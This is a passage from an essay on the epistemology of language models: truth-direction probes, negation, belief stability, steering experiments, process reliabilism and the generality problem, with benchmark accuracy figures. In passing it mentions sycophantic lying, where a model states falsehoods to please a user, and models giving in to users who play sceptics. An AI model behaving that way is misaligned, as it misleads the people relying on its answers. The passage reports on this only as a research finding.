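2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Call this list of numbers h. It typically has thousands of entries.
3. Fit a list of weights w, of the same length, and a single number b, so that p = sigmoid(w·h + b) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers call w a truth direction.
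4. Test the probe on statements it hasn't had in training, including statements on other topics and negated ones such as "Riga is not in Latvia".
5. Move the activations along the direction, replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the size and sign of the push. Let the rest of the network run, and see whether the model's answer changes.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, and fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement with activations (1.2, 0.4) gets sigmoid(2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5) = sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82, so the probe classifies it as true. A statement with activations (0.1, 0.9) gets sigmoid(−1.2), or about 0.23. If researchers add αw to the first statement's activations, with α = −0.6, the activations become (0, 1) and the probe's output falls to about 0.18.

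Moving the activations along the probe's own direction changes the probe's score by construction, so the fall in that score doesn't show whether the model now treats the statement as false. That has to be tested in the model's own outputs, because the model has no access to the probe.

Good results in step 4 support accuracy, and if they hold for negations and new topics, they also support coherence and uniformity. Only step 5 tests whether the model uses the direction. Neither step alone shows whether the direction tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as common opinion.

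### The early probes and the problem of negation

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to fit a probe without labelling statements as true or false. They looked for a direction in the model's internal states that classified statements consistently, so that a statement and its negation didn't both come out true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labelled statements and achieved high accuracy.

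Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that both methods failed on negations. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they let the probes train on other negated sentences. The probes had presumably picked up something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in sentences containing "not". Herrmann and Levinstein think Burns's method failed because many properties besides truth are coherent. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they mostly don't believe its negation, so "most Westerners believe it" is also a coherent property.

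These failures prompted a search for states that stay coherent when statements are negated or combined. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried to find where a model stores the truth of a statement. They ran the model on a true statement and on a false one, then copied activations from the first run into the second, a few at a time, to see which ones affected the model's verdict. One group of influential activations probably encoded the city named in the statement, another encoded the verdict, and a third seemed to encode whether the statement was true. Marks and Tegmark could get the model to treat false statements as true by changing activations along a truth direction.

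### How far truth directions carry over

Later work suggests that some of the failures on negations came from probing the wrong layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts at each layer of a network separated true from false simple facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between the fourth and tenth layers, however, they classified nearly every negated fact backwards, scoring close to 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Scoring near 0 requires as much information as scoring near 1. Perhaps the early layers encode the link between "Riga" and "Latvia" before the network has taken account of the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well.

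*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that probes generalise well to other logical forms and other sources of information.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a wider test covering five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please a user. A probe trained on all these domains together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction exists, but training on one domain often didn't find it. The researchers conclude that a network contains a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. A measure of the angle between two domains' directions predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained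 on one would work on the other (R² = 0.98).

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports worse results for standard probes and argues that they rest on three false assumptions: that true and false lie at opposite ends of one line, that a model agrees with researchers about which statements are true, and that the last token carries the whole signal. The first assumption leaves no room for statements about which the model has no information. For example, a probe with only two answers must classify "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, although neither place exists.

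Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that uses every token and has three possible answers: true, false and neither. They tested it against older probes on 16 models, using thousands of statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The older probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false, and they didn't generalize well from one subject to another. The new probe did better on both counts. Its directions for "true" and "false" weren't opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are fully independent.

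The third answer, "neither", matters because a believer must be able to have no opinion. It is unclear whether the new probe has found such a state, because all the "neither" statements use made-up names, and the probe may just be detecting that the names are unfamiliar. A better test would use statements about real things where the model has had too little evidence to decide whether the statement is true.

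Probes can decode truth from many models, at least for simple facts and at the right layers. This is fairly good evidence of accuracy and some evidence of uniformity. Most of the evidence comes from models with published weights, and the 16 models in the *Trilemma* study have at most about 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If results keep improving with capability, they should be better for larger models.

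### How well a model's beliefs fit together

Suppose that a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile than the belief about Paris, although the two look equally strong when researchers test them one at a time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this fragility. Using the three-answer probe, they sort statements into ones the model believes, disbelieves or has no opinion on. The stability of a belief P is then

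γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x ranges over all the other statements in the same subject area that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of any statement that the probe counts as believed. To estimate Pr(P | x), the probability of P given x, they run the probe on a sentence of the form "Given x, P".

In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. How strongly a model supported a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. Beliefs that were unusually fragile in one model also tended to be unusually fragile in others.

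A stability of 0.71 is not very impressive, because most pairs of medical facts are unrelated, and learning one should rarely make a careful thinker give up another. But the low score may be partly due to the measurement, since a different way of estimating Pr(P | x) moved the scores closer to 1. Dies and colleagues therefore trust the rankings more than the numbers.

They also checked whether the probabilities satisfied the rules of a version of probability theory that allows for "neither". No more than 0.21 per cent of the pairs in any model and subject satisfied them exactly, but the violations were mostly small. In the typical model, making the probabilities consistent meant adjusting each by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, and by 5 or 6 points for medicines and words. People's credences aren't perfectly consistent either, so this is decent support for coherence.

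Dies and colleagues tested whether the stability of a belief affects what a model says. They paired beliefs that had about the same probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then had a user disagree three times. On average, the model's answer moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the margin of error included zero. The internal measure is therefore probably connected with behaviour, but only weakly. Stability is also not always good because, as Dies and colleagues say, a false belief that survived all the evidence against it would be very stable.

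### Whether models use what probes decode

Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they don't control how the tree grows. Millière and Buckner explain that most philosophical theories of representation therefore require both that a state carry information about something and that the system use that information. A probe might be able to decode from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even if the model doesn't use that information.

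Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used unfinished sentences, such as "The city of Riga is in", to test whether a model uses the directions that probes find in its activations. They pushed the activations along each direction, towards "true" or "false", and measured how much the probability of "Latvia" changed compared with that of a random word of the same length. They needed the comparison because a crude push can change the probability of every word. At the strongest setting, their own probe's direction had an effect of 0.439 standard deviations specifically on the correct word, compared with 0.155 for the direction from Marks and Tegmark's simpler method. A third probe's direction had an effect of 0.411 even though the probe was poor at classifying statements on new subjects, so a direction can evidently influence the output without being a good guide to what is true.

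Other work also suggests that models use the information probes detect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports a probe that separated true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and later layers of the small model Llama 3 8B. The researchers then put false sentences before a factual question, which tends to make a model give another false answer. Shifting the activations towards "true" tended to raise the probability of the right answer despite the false sentences.

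In some clear cases, a model also encodes information that it doesn't seem to use. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) compares two models that make recommendations. Researchers changed the belief encoded in each model and checked whether its recommendation changed to match. The accuracy was 0.77 for one model and 0.52 for the other, where guessing would give 0.5, so the second model's encoded beliefs apparently had almost no effect on what it recommended. Even in the first model, the researchers could decode the belief in the upper layers but could no longer change the recommendation by altering it there, perhaps because the model had already used the information.

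In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe of the small model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but changing activations along the probe's direction didn't stop the model from stating the falsehood. Perhaps the model doesn't use its information about the premise, or perhaps it uses that information in a form the probe missed. The second explanation seems quite likely, because a different way of reading the activations worked much better for changing the model's answers.

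A direction that works in one context may fail in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a direction that pushed a model towards factual answers when there was no earlier conversation. After a long conversation about chakras, the same push made its answers less factual. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found a related problem with the probes they tested. These responded to earlier sentences that supported or contradicted a statement, as they should, but they often also responded to irrelevant sentences.

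The model in the chakras case may still have beliefs. The conversation may have changed which character the model was playing, and the direction may track what that character would accept. If so, the beliefs may belong to the persona or the single conversation rather than to the weights. Or the model may store truth differently after such a conversation, and researchers would have to look for a new direction. In either case, they can't fit a probe once and rely on it for the rest of a conversation.

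The experiments support the use condition for some models, facts and settings. That is enough to reject the claim of Quattrociocchi and colleagues that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones, but not to conclude that a belief-like state caused a particular answer.

### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

A probe of a model's internal states can sometimes identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. They find that models consistently encode more about the right answers internally than they express in their outputs, though the size of the gap varies. In the most extreme cases, a probe identifies the right answer perfectly, but the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

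Whether this is knowledge depends on the theory of belief. For a dispositionalist, a model that almost never gives the right answer hardly believes it, although it might recognise the answer in a list and so have some of the dispositions that make up the belief. A representationalist can say that the model has the belief but something prevents it from expressing it, as when a person has a name on the tip of the tongue. But Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition still applies, so a state that influences nothing the model does is closer to unused stored information than to a belief.

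Albert writes down 1603 in the history quiz while thinking that he is guessing. He has the right answer in memory, and his memory guides what he writes, so he lacks only confidence. In Gekhman's extreme cases, the information in the model doesn't guide what it writes. Anyone who hesitates to say that Albert knows the date should therefore be more hesitant to say that the model knows the answer.

In practice, though, if developers attach a probe to the model and let the probe choose among candidate answers, the combined system will use information that the model didn't use on its own.

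### Truth or common opinion

A model could have a state that researchers can decode and that guides its answers, but that tracks what most people say rather than what is true. For most of the statements in these experiments, the two coincide. Riga is in Latvia, for example, and nearly everyone who has written about it says so. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this overlap is hard to avoid, because researchers need uncontroversial facts to train and test a probe.

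The best test cases would be popular myths, such as the claim that goldfish have a memory of only a few seconds. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities classifies the goldfish myth as true. The direction the probe uses may be tracking common opinion, or it may be tracking the model's beliefs, in which case the model believes the myth. We can't tell which from the researchers' label "false", because it records what the researchers believe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make the same point when they reject the assumption that a model agrees with its testers.

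The model's behavior on other tasks could help show whether the probe tracks what the model believes or what people say. For example, researchers could ask the model to plan an experiment in which goldfish learn to press a lever for food. If the plan relies on the fish remembering their training from one day to the next, but the probe still classifies the myth that goldfish forget within seconds as true, the probe is probably tracking what people say.

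Existing results bear only indirectly on whether probes detect literal truth. The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* generally worked across factual and fictional truths. It is right to say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, but no such man lived there, so a direction that covers both kinds of statement may represent something like "the accepted answer". The paper also reports separate directions for particular domains, which were more effective than the general ones at changing what a model said. These domain-specific directions may therefore be closer to literal truth in their own domains, but nobody has shown that they are.

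*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* offers a reason why pretraining would produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can tell these two kinds of text apart will predict the next sentence better. Training for plausible text can therefore produce a state that correlates with truth. But the same mechanism would also work for any other feature that distinguishes kinds of text, such as being what biologists say or what believers in chakras say.

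Role-play offers another way to separate truth from opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) contrasts claims that people of a particular era believed with claims that were false in that era, to distinguish a model that is only playing a character from one that has adopted the character's beliefs. It also describes earlier work in which Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models to accept invented facts. Many of these facts came to behave much like the models' other knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. This suggests that whether a model accepts a claim depends partly on how well the claim fits with the rest of what the model has learned, and not only on how often the model has read it.

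A false belief is still a belief, so a state doesn't have to track the truth to be one. But if a state tracks only what people say, it may represent "people say that p" and not p, in which case the model has a belief about what people say but not about whether p is true. Millière and Buckner explain that decoding and steering can't settle what a state represents. A state counts as a representation only if it can be wrong, which requires that there be something it is supposed to track. Many philosophers think this depends on what the state was selected for, so a frog's fly-detecting state is mistaken when a bee sets it off.

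For a language model, the relevant selection is training. Pretraining selects states that help to predict text, which seems to favour states that represent "people say that p" rather than p itself. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can change this, because raters partly reward factual accuracy and so training favours states that help the model represent the world accurately. On their view, a state that represented common opinion in the base model could come to represent the truth in the assistant. Their argument is stronger for answers that a program checks against a key than for answers that people rate, since raters may share a mistake.

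## Process reliabilism: knowledge from a process that usually gets things right

If a language model has beliefs, or belief-like states, the next condition for knowledge is justification. According to process reliabilism, this depends on how the model formed the belief. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the theory its classic form. Goldman wanted to explain justification without using terms such as "evidence" or "good grounds", which already presuppose it, so he started from examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to justified ones. He proposed that the difference arises because the first group of processes often produce errors and the second mostly produce truths. This also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly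 from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away, because people make more mistakes about distant animals.

### Goldman's two rules

The reliability of a process is the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs it produces. Goldman set no threshold, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it below 100 per cent but presumably well above 50, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman also left open whether to count only the beliefs a process actually produces, or also those it would produce in realistic situations that never arise. By a process he meant a repeatable procedure, such as vision, since a single event has no success rate. (It is often unclear which procedure to count, and this is the generality problem.)

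Memory and reasoning need a different test, because they start from beliefs the person already has. Someone who reasons perfectly from false premises can't be expected to reach the truth, and a perfect memory preserves mistakes. Goldman called such processes belief-dependent and required only that they be conditionally reliable, meaning that they mostly produce true beliefs when they start from true ones. This gave him two rules:

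1. If a belief results from a reliable process that doesn't start from other beliefs, it is justified.
2. If a belief results from a conditionally reliable process that starts from other beliefs, and those beliefs are justified, it is justified.

Under process reliabilism, a belief is justified only if its history is sound all the way back. A woman who learned from a good encyclopedia that Lincoln was born in 1809 is still justified in believing it after she forgets the encyclopedia. But a conclusion that a detective reaches by reasoning brilliantly from a baseless rumour isn't justified, because only the last part of its history is sound.

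Goldman acknowledged that small risks can add up under these rules. If each step in a ten-step argument is right 90 per cent of the time when the step before it is right, all ten are right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), yet the conclusion could still count as justified under the rules. Goldman replied that his theory describes the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem. The problem is more serious for a model that writes out hundreds of steps before it answers, unless it corrects its mistakes along the way.

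### Unreliable, or only badly supplied

A bare model produces the answer that Riga is the capital of Latvia in two main stages. Training turns text into weights, and recall turns the weights and the question into an answer. Recall is similar to memory, so it has to be conditionally reliable. Training is harder to classify. Its input is testimony, since the text consists largely of what people have said about the world. But a network can't yet understand testimony when training begins, so in Goldman's terms early training seems closer to vision than to reasoning, with tokens as input and belief-like states as output.

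This affects how much false training text matters. Suppose that 80 per cent of the claims in the text are true, that the model stores 95 per cent of claims correctly, and that any claim it garbles comes out false. Its conditional reliability is then 95 per cent, but only 76 per cent of what it has stored is true (0.95 × 0.80). If training is like vision, the lower figure matters. If we instead count the writers' beliefs as the starting point, the higher figure matters, but the second rule then requires those beliefs to be justified. Either way, blaming the false text rather than the process does little to justify the model's false beliefs. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) makes a similar point about Ken, who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that cats are better than dogs, and infers that both are true. His inference is conditionally reliable, but his conclusion is as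 absurd as the beliefs he started from.

Counting the writers of the training text as part of the process has one advantage for the model. Each belief then depends on its own sources, so myths about goldfish don't count against what the model has learned about Latvia. Goldman would not have counted the writers, because he restricted the process to events inside the believer's nervous system. Sanford Goldberg disagrees with that restriction. In his example, a man sees something under conditions not quite good enough to justify his belief, and tells a friend. The friend listens perfectly well, but Goldberg holds that her belief isn't justified either. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, likewise treats justification as distributed across groups of people. On a view like this, a model could reliably pass on what other people have justified.

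False text also doesn't always make a model less reliable. Suppose that on each of a hundred questions, 70 per cent of the texts give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones. A model that learns these frequencies and always gives the most common answer will get all hundred right. Now suppose that the texts on 70 of the questions are all correct, but the texts on the other 30 all repeat a myth. The same model will get 30 questions wrong, although the share of true text is still 70 per cent. Errors that authors share are therefore much worse for a model than errors they make independently.

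### Paul's account of what a model could know

The philosopher L. A. Paul applied a reliabilist idea directly to language models in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. On her account, a model can know something if it meets three conditions:

- It has an instrumental belief, which is a thinner kind of state than a belief in the full sense.
- The belief is true.
- The belief is justified because the model reliably succeeds in the context in question.

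Paul has reservations about whether present models are reliable enough to meet the third condition.

The second condition is the traditional one. The third is close to Goldman's view if success means getting the truth. If success meant being useful, a model could qualify by giving false answers that work, as a sailor can navigate well by assuming that the stars go round the Earth. Success in a context is also a weaker requirement than Goldman's, because a good record in one context doesn't guarantee that reliable processes produced the belief.

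Whether Paul has redefined knowledge depends mainly on the first condition. A philosopher who thinks that belief takes feeling or conscious thought will say that she is describing something other than knowledge. A dispositionalist, or someone like Dretske who thinks that frogs know things, may have few objections. Her account is also stricter than the looser, everyday sense of "know", which a lucky guess can satisfy. It therefore seems fair to call her account a description of knowledge if one already accepts externalism and a thin notion of belief, and a redefinition otherwise. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, ask separately whether models have justified true beliefs and, if not, whether some alternative form of knowledge applies to them.

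### How often models are right

Closed-book questions, which a model has to answer without looking anything up, are the most direct test of a bare model's reliability. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first with 57 per cent, and later ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 67 per cent. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than these figures suggest.

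For a reliabilist, 79 per cent understates Claude Fable 5.2's reliability, because a model that declines to answer hasn't necessarily formed a false belief. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. About 87 per cent of the answers it gave were therefore right (79 out of 91).

The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. In the earlier ranking with GPT-5.5, models from three companies each led in at least one of these six areas, so the most accurate model overall wasn't the best in every subject. Smaller models' accuracy can vary widely by subject. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 mostly small models in 14 subjects, and each was at least 19 percentage points more accurate in its best subject than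 in its worst, with a gap of 36 points for one model. Psychology and behaviour was the best subject for 17 of the 18. The small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) correctly answered 77 per cent of history questions about events before its training data ended, but only 15 per cent of all cinema questions.

Models are also less accurate about obscure things. This is true of the same small model when it answers short questions, and *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports the accuracy of GPT-5's longer answers. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, starting with one topic and following links to more remote ones.

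| Source | Model | Measure | Obscure or remote | Well known or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | A small model | Questions answered correctly | 33% | 62% |
| *The Chronicles of RiDiC* | GPT-5 | Factuality of long answers | 50–63% | 74–88% |
| *LLMpedia* | GPT-5-mini | Statements confirmed as true | 56% | 94% |

Failing to produce a fact is different from stating a falsehood. Someone who can say only two things about Latvia may still know both. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced only about 26 per cent of the facts the researchers were looking for, but about 84 per cent of its statements were right.

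The encyclopedia figures are harder to interpret. In a sample of the articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, checkers confirmed 68.4 per cent of the statements, found 1.2 per cent false and couldn't verify 30.5 per cent. The share of true statements could be anywhere from 68 to almost 99 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't make more false statements about remote topics, and that the checkers run out of sources. They may be right, but the small number of proven falsehoods is weak evidence for this, because a false statement about an obscure village is also hard to refute.

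Some of these mistakes may come from failed recall rather than from the training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used 4 million responses from 13 models to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in the test but often failed to recall them, especially when the facts were obscure or the question was reversed. For example, a model might name a minor composer's teacher but be unable to name the composer when given the teacher. Reasoning before answering recovered some of these facts. Because the model had stored the right information, false training text can't explain its wrong answers, which look like a lack of conditional reliability.

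A process that is right about 87 per cent of the time on difficult questions is plausibly reliable enough to justify a belief, while one that is right 50 to 63 per cent of the time probably isn't. The best models should do better than 87 per cent on capitals and famous dates. Paul's reservation therefore seems reasonable for obscure subjects but too cautious for common knowledge.

### The clairvoyant who has no reason to trust himself

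Some philosophers think that even perfect reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. Goldman's two rules count the belief as justified, but BonJour thought it was irrational. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he does so without any reason. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he should dismiss the belief as a hunch.

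A bare model resembles Norman in some ways. It can name Riga as the capital of Latvia without any record of where it learned this, and its explanation of how it knows may be wrong. But most people who know the capital can't remember learning it either, and their explanations of how they know may also be wrong.

Goldman later replied that Norman does have evidence against his power. Norman could reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his strange hunches kept turning out to be true. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby, who has had no chance to notice such a pattern. Through clairvoyance, the baby comes to believe that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to think that this belief is justified, which suggests that the adult's belief is unjustified because he ignores his evidence.

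Unlike the baby, a language model has been trained on text that probably includes reports that models answer common questions well, and others that they invent references to books and court cases. The model therefore has some reason to trust its answer about Latvia and to distrust an obscure reference, although the reports mostly concern earlier models. Whether it uses this information is a separate question that bears on reflective knowledge.

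Goldman had already added a condition about ignored evidence in 1979. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are mostly wrong. Jones has ample reason to trust them but goes on believing his memories, which are in fact accurate. To explain why his beliefs aren't justified, Goldman required that a believer have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Similarly, if a user shows a model a trustworthy notice that a drug's recommended dose has changed, and the model repeats the old dose anyway, its belief isn't justified, even if the notice was a mistake.

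But this condition is too strict. Beddor imagines Harry, who sees a tree in front of him in good light. Harry is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, in his sceptical period, would advise him to believe, and he would take the advice if he thought about it. Unger would tell him to suspend judgment about the tree. It would be odd if this unused talent made Harry's belief unjustified. Language models can make such predictions for almost any well-known sceptic, and they sometimes give in to a user who plays one. Goldman could require only that believers use the processes they *should* use, but then he needs to explain "should" without presupposing justification, because he set out to avoid presupposing it.

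Other reliabilists think the problem is the origin of Norman's clairvoyance. Jack Lyons requires that a belief not based on inference come from what he calls a primal system. Such a system develops through both learning and innate constraints, and the believer can't observe any reasoning behind its results. Lyons takes Norman's clairvoyance to be a recent accident, perhaps the result of radioactive waste. A model's recall develops through learning within a fixed architecture, so it might qualify if the architecture counts as an innate constraint. Recall of a fact that engineers inserted directly into the weights probably wouldn't. That case is closer to Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a device that gives him exact and correct beliefs about the temperature.

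Beddor doubts that the origin of a power matters this much. He imagines a species that has evolved clairvoyance, and a girl born without it who acquires it from radioactive waste an hour after birth. Her beliefs seem to him as justified as those of her cousin, who was born with it. John Greco instead requires that a reliable disposition be stable and well integrated with the believer's other dispositions. Norman's power may fail this test if it produces only an occasional, isolated belief. A model's recall is much better integrated, because the model uses it in almost everything it writes. Stability is a bigger problem, at least for models whose answers change when someone rephrases the question.

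Goldman also suggested that people judge beliefs by keeping mental lists of good and bad processes, and that Norman's clairvoyance reminds them of bad ones, such as extrasensory perception. If so, people's verdicts about language models should depend partly on their experience with the models. This might help explain why more computer scientists than philosophers in the survey by Fierro and colleagues said that models know things, though the two groups may also mean different things by "know". Alternatively, the problem may be with the intuition rather than the theory, an option Nagel (2012) considers in *Knowledge and Reliability* for the best-known counterexamples to Goldman's theory.

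Someone who still agrees with BonJour can deny that a model knows the capital of Latvia, on the grounds that the model has no reason to trust itself. This objection would apply equally if developers had trained the model only on true statements. It also casts doubt on whether people know things when they have forgotten where they learned them. BonJour could answer that people have long experience of their own memories and know that those memories are usually right. A language model whose weights don't change between conversations has no such experience, unless someone includes its past results in its training or shows them to it.

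## The generality problem: which process produced the answer, and over which questions

Process reliabilism judges a belief by the success rate of the process that formed it, but each instance of forming a belief belongs to many repeatable kinds of process. Philosophers call the instance a process token and each kind a process type. The generality problem is the problem of deciding which type counts.

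*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gave the problem its standard form. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produced her belief counts as vision, as judging trees by the shape of their leaves, and as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the glass). The last type is very unreliable because most solid obstructions aren't transparent. Until reliabilists choose a type, they can't use their theory to assess Smith's belief.

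Now suppose that a user asks a language model for the birthplace of Johan Brandt, a minor clockmaker of the eighteenth century. The model answers "Odense" from its trained weights alone, and it is right. Brandt is imaginary, and so are these accuracies:

| Process type | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| This model answering any question | 90% |
| This model answering history questions | 85% |
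| This model answering questions about rarely mentioned people | 40% |
| This model answering this question in exactly this wording | 97% |

If justification requires a success rate of 80 per cent, the model's belief is justified under three of the descriptions and unjustified under the other, even though the model, its answer and Brandt are the same in every row.

Broad types hide differences in reliability between kinds of question. Suppose one history question in ten is about a rarely mentioned person, and the model gets 40 per cent of those right and 90 per cent of the others. Its accuracy on history is then 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 per cent. Judging the answer about Brandt by that figure credits it with the model's success on questions about people like Napoleon. Richard Feldman called this the no-distinction problem, in which too broad a type makes beliefs equally justified when they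 clearly aren't.

The narrowest type has the opposite fault, which Feldman called the single-case problem. It makes reliability almost the same thing as being right. All the runs behind the 97 per cent are about the same man, so the figure measures only how consistently the model answers "Odense". A model that had stored the wrong town could answer just as consistently and score close to zero.

### What would count as a solution

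Conee and Feldman set three demands for a solution to the generality problem. One is that it must follow a general rule, because a theorist who chooses process types case by case can always find one that fits a verdict already reached. They compare this with explaining the result of every horse race by saying that "the suitable type" of horse won. A sceptic who judges the model by its record on obscure people and an enthusiast who judges it by its record on everything both fail to meet this demand if they have no further reason for their choice.

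The rule must also give defensible verdicts and stay true to reliabilism. A rule that recognised only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would probably give sensible verdicts, but they would depend on the quality of the evidence rather than the reliability of the process.

Everyday categories are too broad to meet these demands. A quick glance can justify a belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. "Answering from memory" is too broad in the same way, since it covers recalling both Brandt's birthplace and the capital of Latvia.

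Mark Heller proposed that context determines the relevant type of process. A teacher choosing a general reference tool might have the model's whole record in mind, while a biographer might have in mind its record on obscure people. Conee and Feldman reply that people can have the wrong process in mind. Suppose Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in bad light and concludes that Smith doesn't know what it is, when Smith has in fact recognised its song. Likewise, a user may think the model looked Brandt up on the web when it answered from its weights, but the user's mistake can't make the answer more reliable.

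Another option is to count every type. Mark Wunderlich explored this idea but didn't settle on a way to combine the types. With a simple average, whether a belief is justified can depend on which types we include. The four accuracies in the table average 78 per cent, just below the threshold. Adding a fifth type, "this model answering in English", with an accuracy of 90 per cent, raises the average to 80.4 per cent and makes the belief justified.

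### Evidence and ordinary descriptions

In *A well-founded solution to the generality problem*, Comesaña (2006) proposes that when someone believes p on the basis of evidence E, the relevant process type is believing p on the basis of E, and the belief is justified if that type is reliable. This works well when a model is given a document. If the user pastes in a parish register that records Brandt's birthplace as Odense, the type is "believing, on the basis of a parish register, that Brandt was born in Odense".

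The bare model's evidence is less clear. It might be the question, or the inclination to continue with "Odense", which Cappelen and Dever tentatively treat as evidence. Either way, the type is defined partly by the particular belief about Brandt. His birthplace never changes, so every actual belief of this type is true, and the type is perfectly reliable. The model's belief then counts as justified, but so would a lucky guess based on the same evidence. To avoid this, Comesaña can count possible cases in which Brandt was born somewhere else. The verdict then depends on whether the training text, and with it the model's inclination, would also have been different.

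In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons objects that Comesaña ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief. An example from Conee and Feldman, though aimed at a different proposal, shows why this matters. Jones counts the tiny notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. Only elm leaves have that many notches, so his evidence is as reliable as a botanist's, but his method is absurd. A model might similarly reach "Odense" by using a good clue in a bad way.

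Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson identify the process type from how people describe the process. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011), Olsson argues that the dispute is partly empirical, because it depends on how often people agree about a process's reliability. Conee and Feldman are pessimistic about this. Olsson thinks research in cognitive psychology supports a more optimistic view, but he also calls for new experiments. Jönsson later tested the idea and found that people tend to choose the same verbs, such as "seeing", "hearing" or "speculating", and seldom mention more specific conditions.

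If people describe the model as remembering Brandt's birthplace, the process type is broad and the belief is probably justified. But they may not agree on the verb, because they haven't had centuries to settle on how to describe language models, as they have with each other. Someone who accepts the training argument might say that the model guessed the next word, and guessing is a standard example of an unreliable process.

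Jönsson's version has a further difficulty because it uses the judging person's own estimate of reliability. Two users who agree on the verb but disagree about how reliable the model is would therefore reach different verdicts, each correct relative to the user who made it. Lyons thinks that such proposals explain why people call beliefs justified, and that this may have little to do with which beliefs are justified.

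### Splitting types by what affects accuracy

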